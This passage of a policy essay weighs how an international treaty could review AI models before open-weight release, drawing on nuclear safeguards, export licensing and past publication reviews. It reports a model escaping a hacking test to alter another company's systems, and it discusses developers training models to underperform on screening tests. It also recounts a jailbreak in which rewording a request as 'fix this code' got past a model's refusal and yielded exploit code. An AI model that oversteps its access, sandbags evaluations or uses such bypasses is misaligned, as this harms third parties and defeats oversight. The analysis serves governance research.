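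Nuclear safeguards are also weakest in the countries an AI treaty would most need to constrain. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are two of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They accept inspections only under voluntary offers, in which the IAEA selects from a list of facilities that the state provides. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for 2024 about these five countries covered only the selected facilities. A release review on the same terms would let the United States and China choose which models could be tested.

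### What an AI treaty could copy

The duty to declare would transfer well to AI. A home state could register its large developers, report their planned training runs and tell the treaty body when a developer had a candidate model. The state would be responsible for the accuracy of these reports, as it is in the nuclear system. INFCIRC/153 also requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets, and AI developers would certainly demand the same protection.

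A treaty body could also keep a standing group of inspectors. The IAEA proposes inspectors to each state, which has 30 days to accept or refuse them. AI testers approved this way in advance could start work as soon as a model arrived. But a state can use its right of refusal to exclude effective inspectors. Iran has withdrawn its acceptance of several inspectors and calls this a sovereign right. INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA's board to act when repeated refusals impede inspections, and an AI treaty would need a similar rule.

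The separation between the IAEA's technical staff and its political board may be the most useful feature to copy. On 4 June 2026 the director general reported that the agency could not account for Iran's enriched uranium. Six days later the governments on the board voted on how to respond, but not on the measurements themselves. They adopted a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, calling on Iran to provide information and access without delay.

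In a release review, this separation of findings from decisions would let testers record that a model could help with a cyberattack even if governments then chose to approve it. The veto that the MIRI draft gives the United States and China would be a problem if it extended to test results. Separation does not remove suspicion, however. Iran accuses the IAEA's director general of bias and of relying on false information from Israel.

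### The case for keeping the analogy

Supporters of the comparison can accept most of these differences, because they do not need the treaty body to issue licences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test powerful models, and deal with any unmanageable risks, before deploying them widely. Inspectors would check whether states had followed the rule. As in the nuclear system, they would have to verify declared activity and look for undeclared activity.

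On this view, each state could license its own developers' models while the treaty body verified that the required tests were done and the results were genuine. That is much closer to what the IAEA does. Baker and colleagues also note that inspectors need not catch a violation directly, since other countries can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of one, as they do with nuclear programs. They think states could eventually verify large-scale AI work through chips, monitoring devices and staff, although engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

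Their methods apply to work that uses thousands of chips for months. They could help establish how a developer trained and tested a model, but would not detect someone fine-tuning a published copy on a few machines. A treaty body would therefore have to finish its checks before a model is published, even if it left licensing to governments.

Governments might not create such a body. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, warns that comparisons with organisations founded decades ago often understate how much international politics has changed. States now tend to adapt existing institutions rather than create new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

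Even a well-run inspectorate would not settle what the licensing standard should be. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could prove a model scored below a limit on a risk test without showing that the limit was low enough.

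## Export licensing and controls on publication as precedents

Export licensing lets governments stop a company from sending something abroad until they decide whether to allow it, a power that nuclear inspectors lack. The United States, Britain and the European Union all license "dual-use" items this way, which are items with both civilian and military uses. A review of models before release could borrow much of the procedure. But export law mostly does not restrict what is already available to the public, and that includes a model's weights once they are published.

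### From application to decision

A licensing system starts with a control list that describes items by their technical properties. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list for dual-use items. An exporter looks up its product and applies for a licence if the rules require one for that product and destination. Sharing technology within the country can also count as an export. If a company in California releases controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export".

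When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews an export license application, it considers the item, its intended use and the reliability of everyone involved. It can also send the application to other agencies, mainly the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. *Part 750*, the BIS regulation on processing applications, sets a deadline for each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed |
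|---|---|---|
| Initial check | BIS, which can approve, move to refuse, return or refer the application | 9 |
| Recommendations | Other agencies | 30 |
| Ruling on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee, a civil servant | 14 |
| Appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 |
| Ruling by majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 |
| Appeal | Any agency that dissents | 5 |
| Ruling by majority vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 |
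| Appeal to the President | Any agency that dissents | 5 |

These periods add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for deciding an application or referring it to the President. Few applications need every stage.

If an agency gives no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. This tacit approval keeps one slow agency from holding up the others, but it does not give the exporter a licence. BIS can also pause the time limits while the applicant answers questions, officials check a buyer, or BIS consults other governments under an international arrangement. An international review would consist largely of such consultation, so copying the consultation exception could leave it with no effective deadline.

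The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has become slower to decide export license applications. It averaged 38 days per application in 2023 and 62 in 2025, according to figures the US-China Business Council (2026) took from official reports. The council's survey of companies also found applications that had been waiting one to two years. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* points to a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, but it gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so the shutdown explains little of the increase.

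BIS rarely refuses applications outright. It denied 2% of 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Marine Link, and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). It presumably returned most of the others without a decision. Agencies settle their disagreements in private, so companies learn little from other firms' cases. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, concedes that this makes it harder for companies to judge which deals to pursue.

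The approval rate is high partly because officials have alternatives to refusal. They can license a sale to one buyer for one purpose, attach conditions, and later send someone to check compliance. These options do not work for open weights, because anyone with an internet connection can download them, so a reviewer cannot assess the recipients or limit the use. The reviewer can judge only the model, and must either clear it for everyone or hold it back.

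### Shared lists and national decisions

Governments coordinate their control lists through groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Techzine's *Fix this code* describes as a voluntary agreement among 42 countries. Members decide by consensus which weapons and dual-use items to control. Each government then writes the list into its own law and decides every licence application itself. Members tell one another about refusals for some items, but one member can still approve a sale that another has refused.

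The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves each member government free to make its own licensing decisions. That freedom does limited damage when the item is a machine tool, because a lenient government's approval lets one buyer have it. With open weights, approval by a single lenient government would be enough to release the model to the whole world. China, home to many of the leading open-weight developers, is also outside the arrangement. A release review built on the Wassenaar pattern would therefore give its members a common standard without stopping the releases that worry them.

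Writing the control list is also difficult. In 2013 Wassenaar members added "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) explain in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that this implicitly extended controls to software vulnerabilities and the code that exploits them for the first time. Defenders handle both every day. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who joined the American experts renegotiating the text, recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. Members agreed on exemptions after several years of talks, and the United States did not issue its own rule until October 2021.

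A treaty body that tried to list dangerous hacking abilities would face the same difficulty, because defenders and attackers can use the same model to find flaws. It would also have much less than eight years to get the wording right.

### The exclusion for published information

US export rules do not apply to most "published" technology and software, meaning technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Textbooks, conference papers and open-source programs qualify. So do open-weight models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

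The exclusion for published information makes sense for a physics textbook, because a licence requirement cannot keep secret what is already in libraries. For a model being considered for open release, it has the odd effect that a company might need a licence to send the weights to one customer in France but not to publish them for everyone.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the only US rule written to control model weights. It added an entry to the export control list for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted any model that its developer had published. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that, for now, the benefits of letting developers publish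 weights outweighed the risks.

The rule's threshold was also so high that, by Epoch AI's estimates, neither GPT-5 nor Kimi K2.5 would have reached it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated allies.

Governments can narrow the exclusion for published material. US rules still cover some published encryption software and ready-to-print 3D gun files posted online. A similar exception for the weights of dangerous models would give American officials a legal basis for reviewing them before release, though developers would probably challenge it in court. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once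 they publish them, but argues that export controls can still help if applied at the right chokepoints, and only there.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The United States first used export controls to cut off access to AI models in June 2026. The models were closed-weight, but the episode is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government stops a release at short notice.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Government testers had examined Fable before its launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*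 (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Moussouris, who read their paper, says they gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

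In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without first publishing a rule. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but did not set out the evidence.

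According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen only a narrow bypass that exposed minor, already known flaws. It argues that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

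After two weeks of talks, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 26 June for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The general public still had no access to Fable 5.

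Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke those promises or if circumstances changed.

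Anthropic had also trained a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Neither the shutdown nor the filter would have worked on published weights.

### The dispute over the directive

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, defended the order as a last resort. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he said the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless also sets out a case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless notes that export controls have long covered software and intangible technology. On this view, officials who fear a dangerous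 export should stop it first and settle the technical argument later.

The need for speed is a good reason to act before all the evidence is in, and it would be a stronger one for open weights, where a delay of hours could make an order useless. But it justifies only a short pause. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with questions that a company under such an order would need answered. They asked what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide and when, and whether the department had compared the models with others, including open-weight ones that remained on sale or free to download (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

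Anthropic's own comparison suggests that the order removed little capability from the world. Every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit from the Amazon report, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The company had privately shown the paper to Moussouris, who reached a similar view and called the behaviour ordinary defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

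The legal basis was also weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never receive the weights. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless finds the government's legal theory plausible on its face, and considers weights the clearest case of controlled technology.

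Export law therefore applies most clearly to private transfers of weights, doubtfully to remote use, and hardly at all to publication. It is unclear whether Commerce could send an "is informed" letter to an American developer that was about to publish. The weights would still be unpublished when the letter arrived, but the developer could argue that publishing them takes them outside the rules.

A court might have clarified some of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a ruling.

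The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner asked whether security concerns were really driving the order, according to CyberScoop. The R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, objected that the government had published no criteria and had left comparable models alone. It also noted that officials had just issued an executive order disclaiming any mandatory approval of models. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, and OpenAI did so, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

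The order may also have helped foreign competitors. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) notes that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders, and it treats the timing as deliberate. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can have affected only its marketing and perhaps its release date. Still, foreign customers had just watched one government turn off a service they paid for, and a downloaded model carries no such risk. An international body would have to persuade those customers that its refusals did not serve American companies or policy.

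### Earlier reviews of papers and code

Governments have also tried to review research before publication. Three cases involved material that its authors wanted to make available to everyone, which makes them closer precedents for reviewing open-weight models than most export licences are.

In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that other governments would use these methods to hide their messages. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA. The agency would promptly suggest any cuts or delays and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for advice, but the final decision would remain the author's.

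Researchers submitted papers through the 1980s, and the agency objected to few of them. In its best-known objection, in 1989, it asked Xerox not to publish encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer had passed a copy of the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online, and Merkle published the work at a conference the following year. Voluntary review placed little burden on authors and kept the agency informed, but it could not stop a paper from spreading once someone outside the scheme had a copy.

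In Daniel Bernstein's case, officials had the power to refuse permission to publish. In 1992 Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department replied in 1993 that he needed one for both the academic paper and the program's source code. He sued in 1995 and won. A panel of federal appeal judges upheld the decision in May 1999, seven years after his first request, partly because the licensing rules lacked the procedural safeguards the Constitution requires.

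The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says the case ended in a settlement that let Bernstein post his work. The government also relaxed its rules on encryption code in January 2000. A judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

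Commentators disagree about whether Bernstein's argument would protect open weights. The judges treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Rozenshtein argues that weights are different because even an expert must run the model or analyse it by computer to learn what its billions of numbers mean. A group including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had warned the government in 2024 that courts might treat weights as speech too. Rozenshtein's distinction seems sound for the weights, but a refusal that also held back the accompanying research paper would raise the same problem as Snuffle.

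In the third case, Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu in 2011 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board recommended in December that the journal *Science* leave key details out of the team's paper, then changed its position in March 2012 after seeing a revised version. The Dutch government separately insisted that sending the manuscript to *Science*, in the United States, required an export licence under EU rules. Fouchier at first planned to publish without one, but he applied under protest in late April. The government approved the application within days, and the paper appeared in June.

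Erasmus went to court to challenge the need for a licence, arguing that Fouchier's paper was covered by exemptions for basic research and for information already in the public domain. A Dutch district court rejected both arguments in September 2013, finding that the paper went beyond basic research and that its combination of methods was new. In July 2015, three years after the paper was published, an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

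The licence came quickly because the argument had already gone on for months and experts had read the paper. A few people can read a manuscript in a day and see most of what an attacker could learn from it. A candidate model needs testing, and the results depend on how much effort the testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do.

### What an international body could take over

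The technical side of licensing would transfer most easily. A treaty body could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, as Wassenaar members do for equipment, and revise it as models improve. It could review applications in fixed stages and treat silence from a consulted government as no objection. Before a refusal became final, it could send the developer written reasons and any changes that might lead to approval, as BIS already does. It could also send every refusal to its members, so that a developer could not apply in another country without that government knowing.

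The decision on release is harder to hand over to an international body. Governments kept licensing decisions under Wassenaar, and a release review would fail if they did so again, because any member could approve the release of a model that the others had refused. The EU's dual-use regulation is a partial precedent. It applies directly in every member state, but national ministries issue the licences, as the Dutch government did for Fouchier. A treaty could go further and forbid the developer's home state to approve publication after the treaty body had found a listed capability. The home state would still issue the order to the developer.

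That order would depend on national enforcement, since a treaty body would have no police or prosecutors of its own. BIS and US prosecutors imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, and BIS officers carried out 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Most of those checks would be useless for open weights because they take place after the item has shipped. Enforcement would have to focus on the developer before the files left its servers, and only its home state could search its offices or prosecute its managers.

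National courts would also remain involved, because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits. A refused developer would probably sue its own government instead, as Bernstein and Erasmus did. An American court could decide that the Constitution protected the release even if the treaty body had found the model dangerous, and courts in other countries could interpret the same treaty differently. EU judges can refer such questions to the Court of Justice, whose answer binds every member state, but without a similar court, each country would have to interpret the treaty for itself.

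Governments would also have to change their own laws before a refusal could take effect. In the United States, that means narrowing the exclusion for published information or passing a separate statute on releasing weights. Until then, American officials would have no clear power to stop a developer from publishing a model that a treaty body had found dangerous.

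## Which models would have to be submitted

A treaty body could not test every model that someone wants to publish, so it would need a submission trigger, a rule for which models developers must send in. The rule could depend on how much computing power was used to train the model, how much was used to modify it afterwards, what the model can do, or which earlier model it came from. Each of these criteria misses some dangerous models, and the United States, China and the European Union have already chosen different ones.

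### Compute thresholds in the treaty proposals

Drafters tend to choose training compute because inspectors can check it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds compute thresholds in four: the MIRI draft, the pause plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

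| Proposal | Training banned above | Permission needed above | Rule for modifying an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP; approval above 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | No threshold |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for any change that increases capability |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold |

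None of these thresholds applies to publication, but a release review could use the same numbers. A threshold at the MIRI cap would cover DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, while one at 10^25 FLOP, where two of the proposals start to require a licence, would cover none of them. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that of gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used slightly more.

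The MIRI draft counts either the actual operations in a run or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. This is meant to keep developers from exploiting the fact that chips can do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers. But the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together, so a company could modify a model in five runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4.5 × 10^22 in total, without any single run reaching the level that requires approval. The draft's technical body could also exempt whole fields, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

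A developer might also hide a run or understate its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones are much harder to find. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. Such a site would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month with its H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Hidden training is a smaller problem for a release review than for a training cap, because nobody can publish a model and keep its existence secret. But if reviewers first learn of a model when its weights appear online, they are too late to review it before release.

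### How distillation avoids a compute threshold

Suppose a company trains a large model that uses 200 billion weights for each token, on 25 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to trigger a review under every threshold in the table except the two bans at 10^27. A second company then has the large model write 500 billion tokens of worked answers, and trains an 8-billion-weight model on them. Training the small model takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11), or 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1,250 times less than the large model. Only the MIRI draft would require permission for that.

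The small model would not match the large one at everything, but it might still have the skill that worries reviewers, especially if the second company chose the answers with that skill in mind. If the company started from a small model that was already public and trained it on five billion tokens, the training would take 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table.

A treaty could count the computation that the large model used to write the answers. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so this would add about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the first example, and the total would still be under 10^24. Counting the large model's own training would put the small model over the threshold, but it would also cover many harmless models, because developers routinely train on text that other models wrote and may not know where all of it came from.

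The remaining option is to make developers disclose which models they learned from. An honest developer could do this easily, but one that had copied a competitor's model in breach of its terms would have good reason to leave it out. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the copying, because a distilled model has its own weights rather than altered copies of the original's. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the compute rules in the EU, Britain and the United States have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures or to detect distillation used to avoid a threshold.

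### A capability trigger needs a test before the test

A rule based on what a model can do would cover a distilled model with dangerous capabilities, whatever its training cost. For instance, developers might have to submit any model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network. But someone would have to test a model for that ability before anyone knew whether it had to be submitted.

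A developer that runs this first test itself has a reason not to try hard, because a low score exempts its model from review. The treaty body could run the test instead, but then developers would have to hand over every model, and the test would no longer limit which models are submitted. A workable compromise would be a short standard test, or screen, that developers run under fixed rules and record, with the treaty body repeating some of the tests.

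Lowering the threshold for submission on such a screen catches more dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones to review. Suppose ten of 200 candidate models are dangerous. A screen that flags eight of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones produces 27 submissions and misses two dangerous models. If the treaty body lowers the threshold so that the screen flags nine dangerous models and two-fifths of the harmless ones, it receives 85 submissions and misses one dangerous model. Because nobody can recall published weights, the lower threshold is probably the better choice, but the reviewer would need about three times the capacity.

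Developers could also train a model to do badly on a screening test if they knew the questions. The US government keeps its benchmark for hacking ability classified, which makes this harder, but it also means that a developer cannot run the test itself and has to ask officials whether its model is covered.

Compute and capability tests work better together than either does alone. A treaty could require review of every model above 10^24 FLOP and a capability screen for every smaller release candidate from a professional developer. This would catch the mid-sized models that a 10^25 threshold misses and give the reviewer a chance to catch distilled ones. It would do little about people who modify a model after its release.

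### One model and three derivatives

For example, a developer might train a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The treaty body tests the model, finds its hacking ability tolerable and clears it, and the developer publishes the weights.

A company in another country fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of hacking exercises, which takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP and makes it much better at hacking. Someone else compresses the result by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which shrinks the files from 400 gigabytes to 100. A third party merges the fine-tuned model with another version of the original that was trained to carry out long tasks unaided, by averaging the two models' weights. Neither the compression nor the merge involves any training.

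| Trigger | Fine-tuned model | Compressed copy | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Total compute above 10^25 FLOP, including the original's | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Post-training compute above 10^22 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Measured capability | Caught, if the screen covers hacking | Caught, if compression leaves the skill intact | Caught, if merging leaves the skill intact |
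| Derivation from a listed model | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The post-training trigger, meant for modifications, covers none of the three. The fine-tuning used less than a hundredth of the compute that would require approval under the MIRI draft. A limit low enough to cover it would also apply to students and small businesses making ordinary changes.

All three would have to be submitted if the rules counted the original model's compute, or if they listed the original and covered everything made from it. So would a version a hospital has adapted to summarise patient notes, and every compressed copy a hobbyist makes to fit a smaller machine. The treaty body would have to examine thousands of models that are no more dangerous than the one it had already cleared. These rules also depend on people disclosing which model they started from. Cryptographic hashes could not confirm this, because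 the weights have changed. Comparing the weights could often reveal the connection, but only to someone who had both sets.

The capability trigger is the only trigger that distinguishes the hacking model from the hospital's. *A Narrow Path* proposes a licence for changes that increase capability, which would also distinguish them. That licence would probably not cover the compressed copy, which is no more capable than the original model but can run on cheaper machines. Both rules require someone to test the new model, and some derivatives are made by anonymous individuals who will not do so.

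A draft statute by the American policy analyst Dean Ball would make anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially modifies its weights the developer of the new version. This makes it clear who should submit the model and works well for a company with an office and a reputation to protect, but it does not help when someone uploads the weights under a false name.

A treaty body therefore could not rely on reviewing each derivative. Clearing an original would in effect clear everything that people could cheaply make from it, so the body would have to test the original with that in mind. Separate submission would then make sense for the few derivatives that used a lot of new compute or came from professional developers and scored above the threshold on a screening test.

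### The American order and its exemption for open weights

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration used export controls against Anthropic. The order selects models by capability. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

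Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered while they are still building it. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", who can use it early to protect critical infrastructure. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as the basis for mandatory licensing of a model's development, publication or release. The order's text does not exclude open-weight models.

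The exclusion came on 4 August, when officials showed AI companies the framework that puts the order into practice. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering American companies' open-weight models. Chinese models are outside the framework too, since it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that "China doesn't care about that."

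The administration has not published the framework, so companies outside the meetings have had to rely on leaks. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that the benchmark may need to be secret but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. *SCOOP* also reports that officials have told companies the framework may be extended to open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a similar account in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), adding that an open-weight model might face review if its abilities increased sharply.

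In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticizes the exemption, which he attributes partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but does not think this should exempt them from a safety review.

His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. A contractor set up a hacking test wrongly, which let version 1.1, a closed model, get onto the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, so the exemption takes that version out of the review, even though Meta could not recall the published weights if the model behaved the same way. Any review trigger that depends on how a developer plans to distribute a model risks the same result.

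Defenders of the exemption can reply that reviewing safeguards is pointless when users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. That is true but does not fully answer the objection, because the developer of a closed model can still intervene. A better answer is to test an open model without its safeguards. If it cannot do serious harm in that state, it does not matter that users can remove the safeguards.

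The other common defence is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since copies spread worldwide within minutes. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. His answer, like his hosting proposal, relies on sites and cloud companies that American law can reach. The defence is much weaker for an unreleased model, because no copies have spread yet.

The exemption also fits badly with the order's purpose. Officials want early access so that hospitals, banks and utilities can fix their weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. That head start matters more for open-weight models, because attackers can keep a copy permanently.

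### China's filing rules

China's main rule for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The requirement therefore depends on the kind of service and its audience, not on the model's training compute or hacking ability.

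The assessment reflects the same concerns. A technical standard issued in 2024 required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and models had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample. The questions concentrated on topics such as banned political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, so a chatbot that was very good at breaking into networks could still pass.

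The measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Publishing weights on a foreign site does not clearly count as offering a public service in China, so a developer could probably release a model abroad without going through this procedure. However, companies such as Moonshot also run chatbots in China, and those need to go through it.

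Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing could certainly prevent Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not regard the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. In July, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise to leave open models alone. Webster points out that Xi asked in the same speech for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has yet to decide how to balance the two.

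Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to crack down on open releases, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need and the best models require expensive hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible cause. Beijing also has a reason to allow open releases, which have won Chinese companies users, investment and goodwill abroad. The evidence suggests that Beijing will tolerate them until one hurts China, but this is a poor basis for predicting what it would accept in a treaty.

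### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need the Commission's approval to release the model. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

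The Act partly exempts developers of open-source models. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation otherwise required for regulators and for companies building on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that count as a systemic risk, so above the threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. The Commission also defines "open-source" narrowly. Its 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require certain commercial users to obtain separate permission, so Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify.

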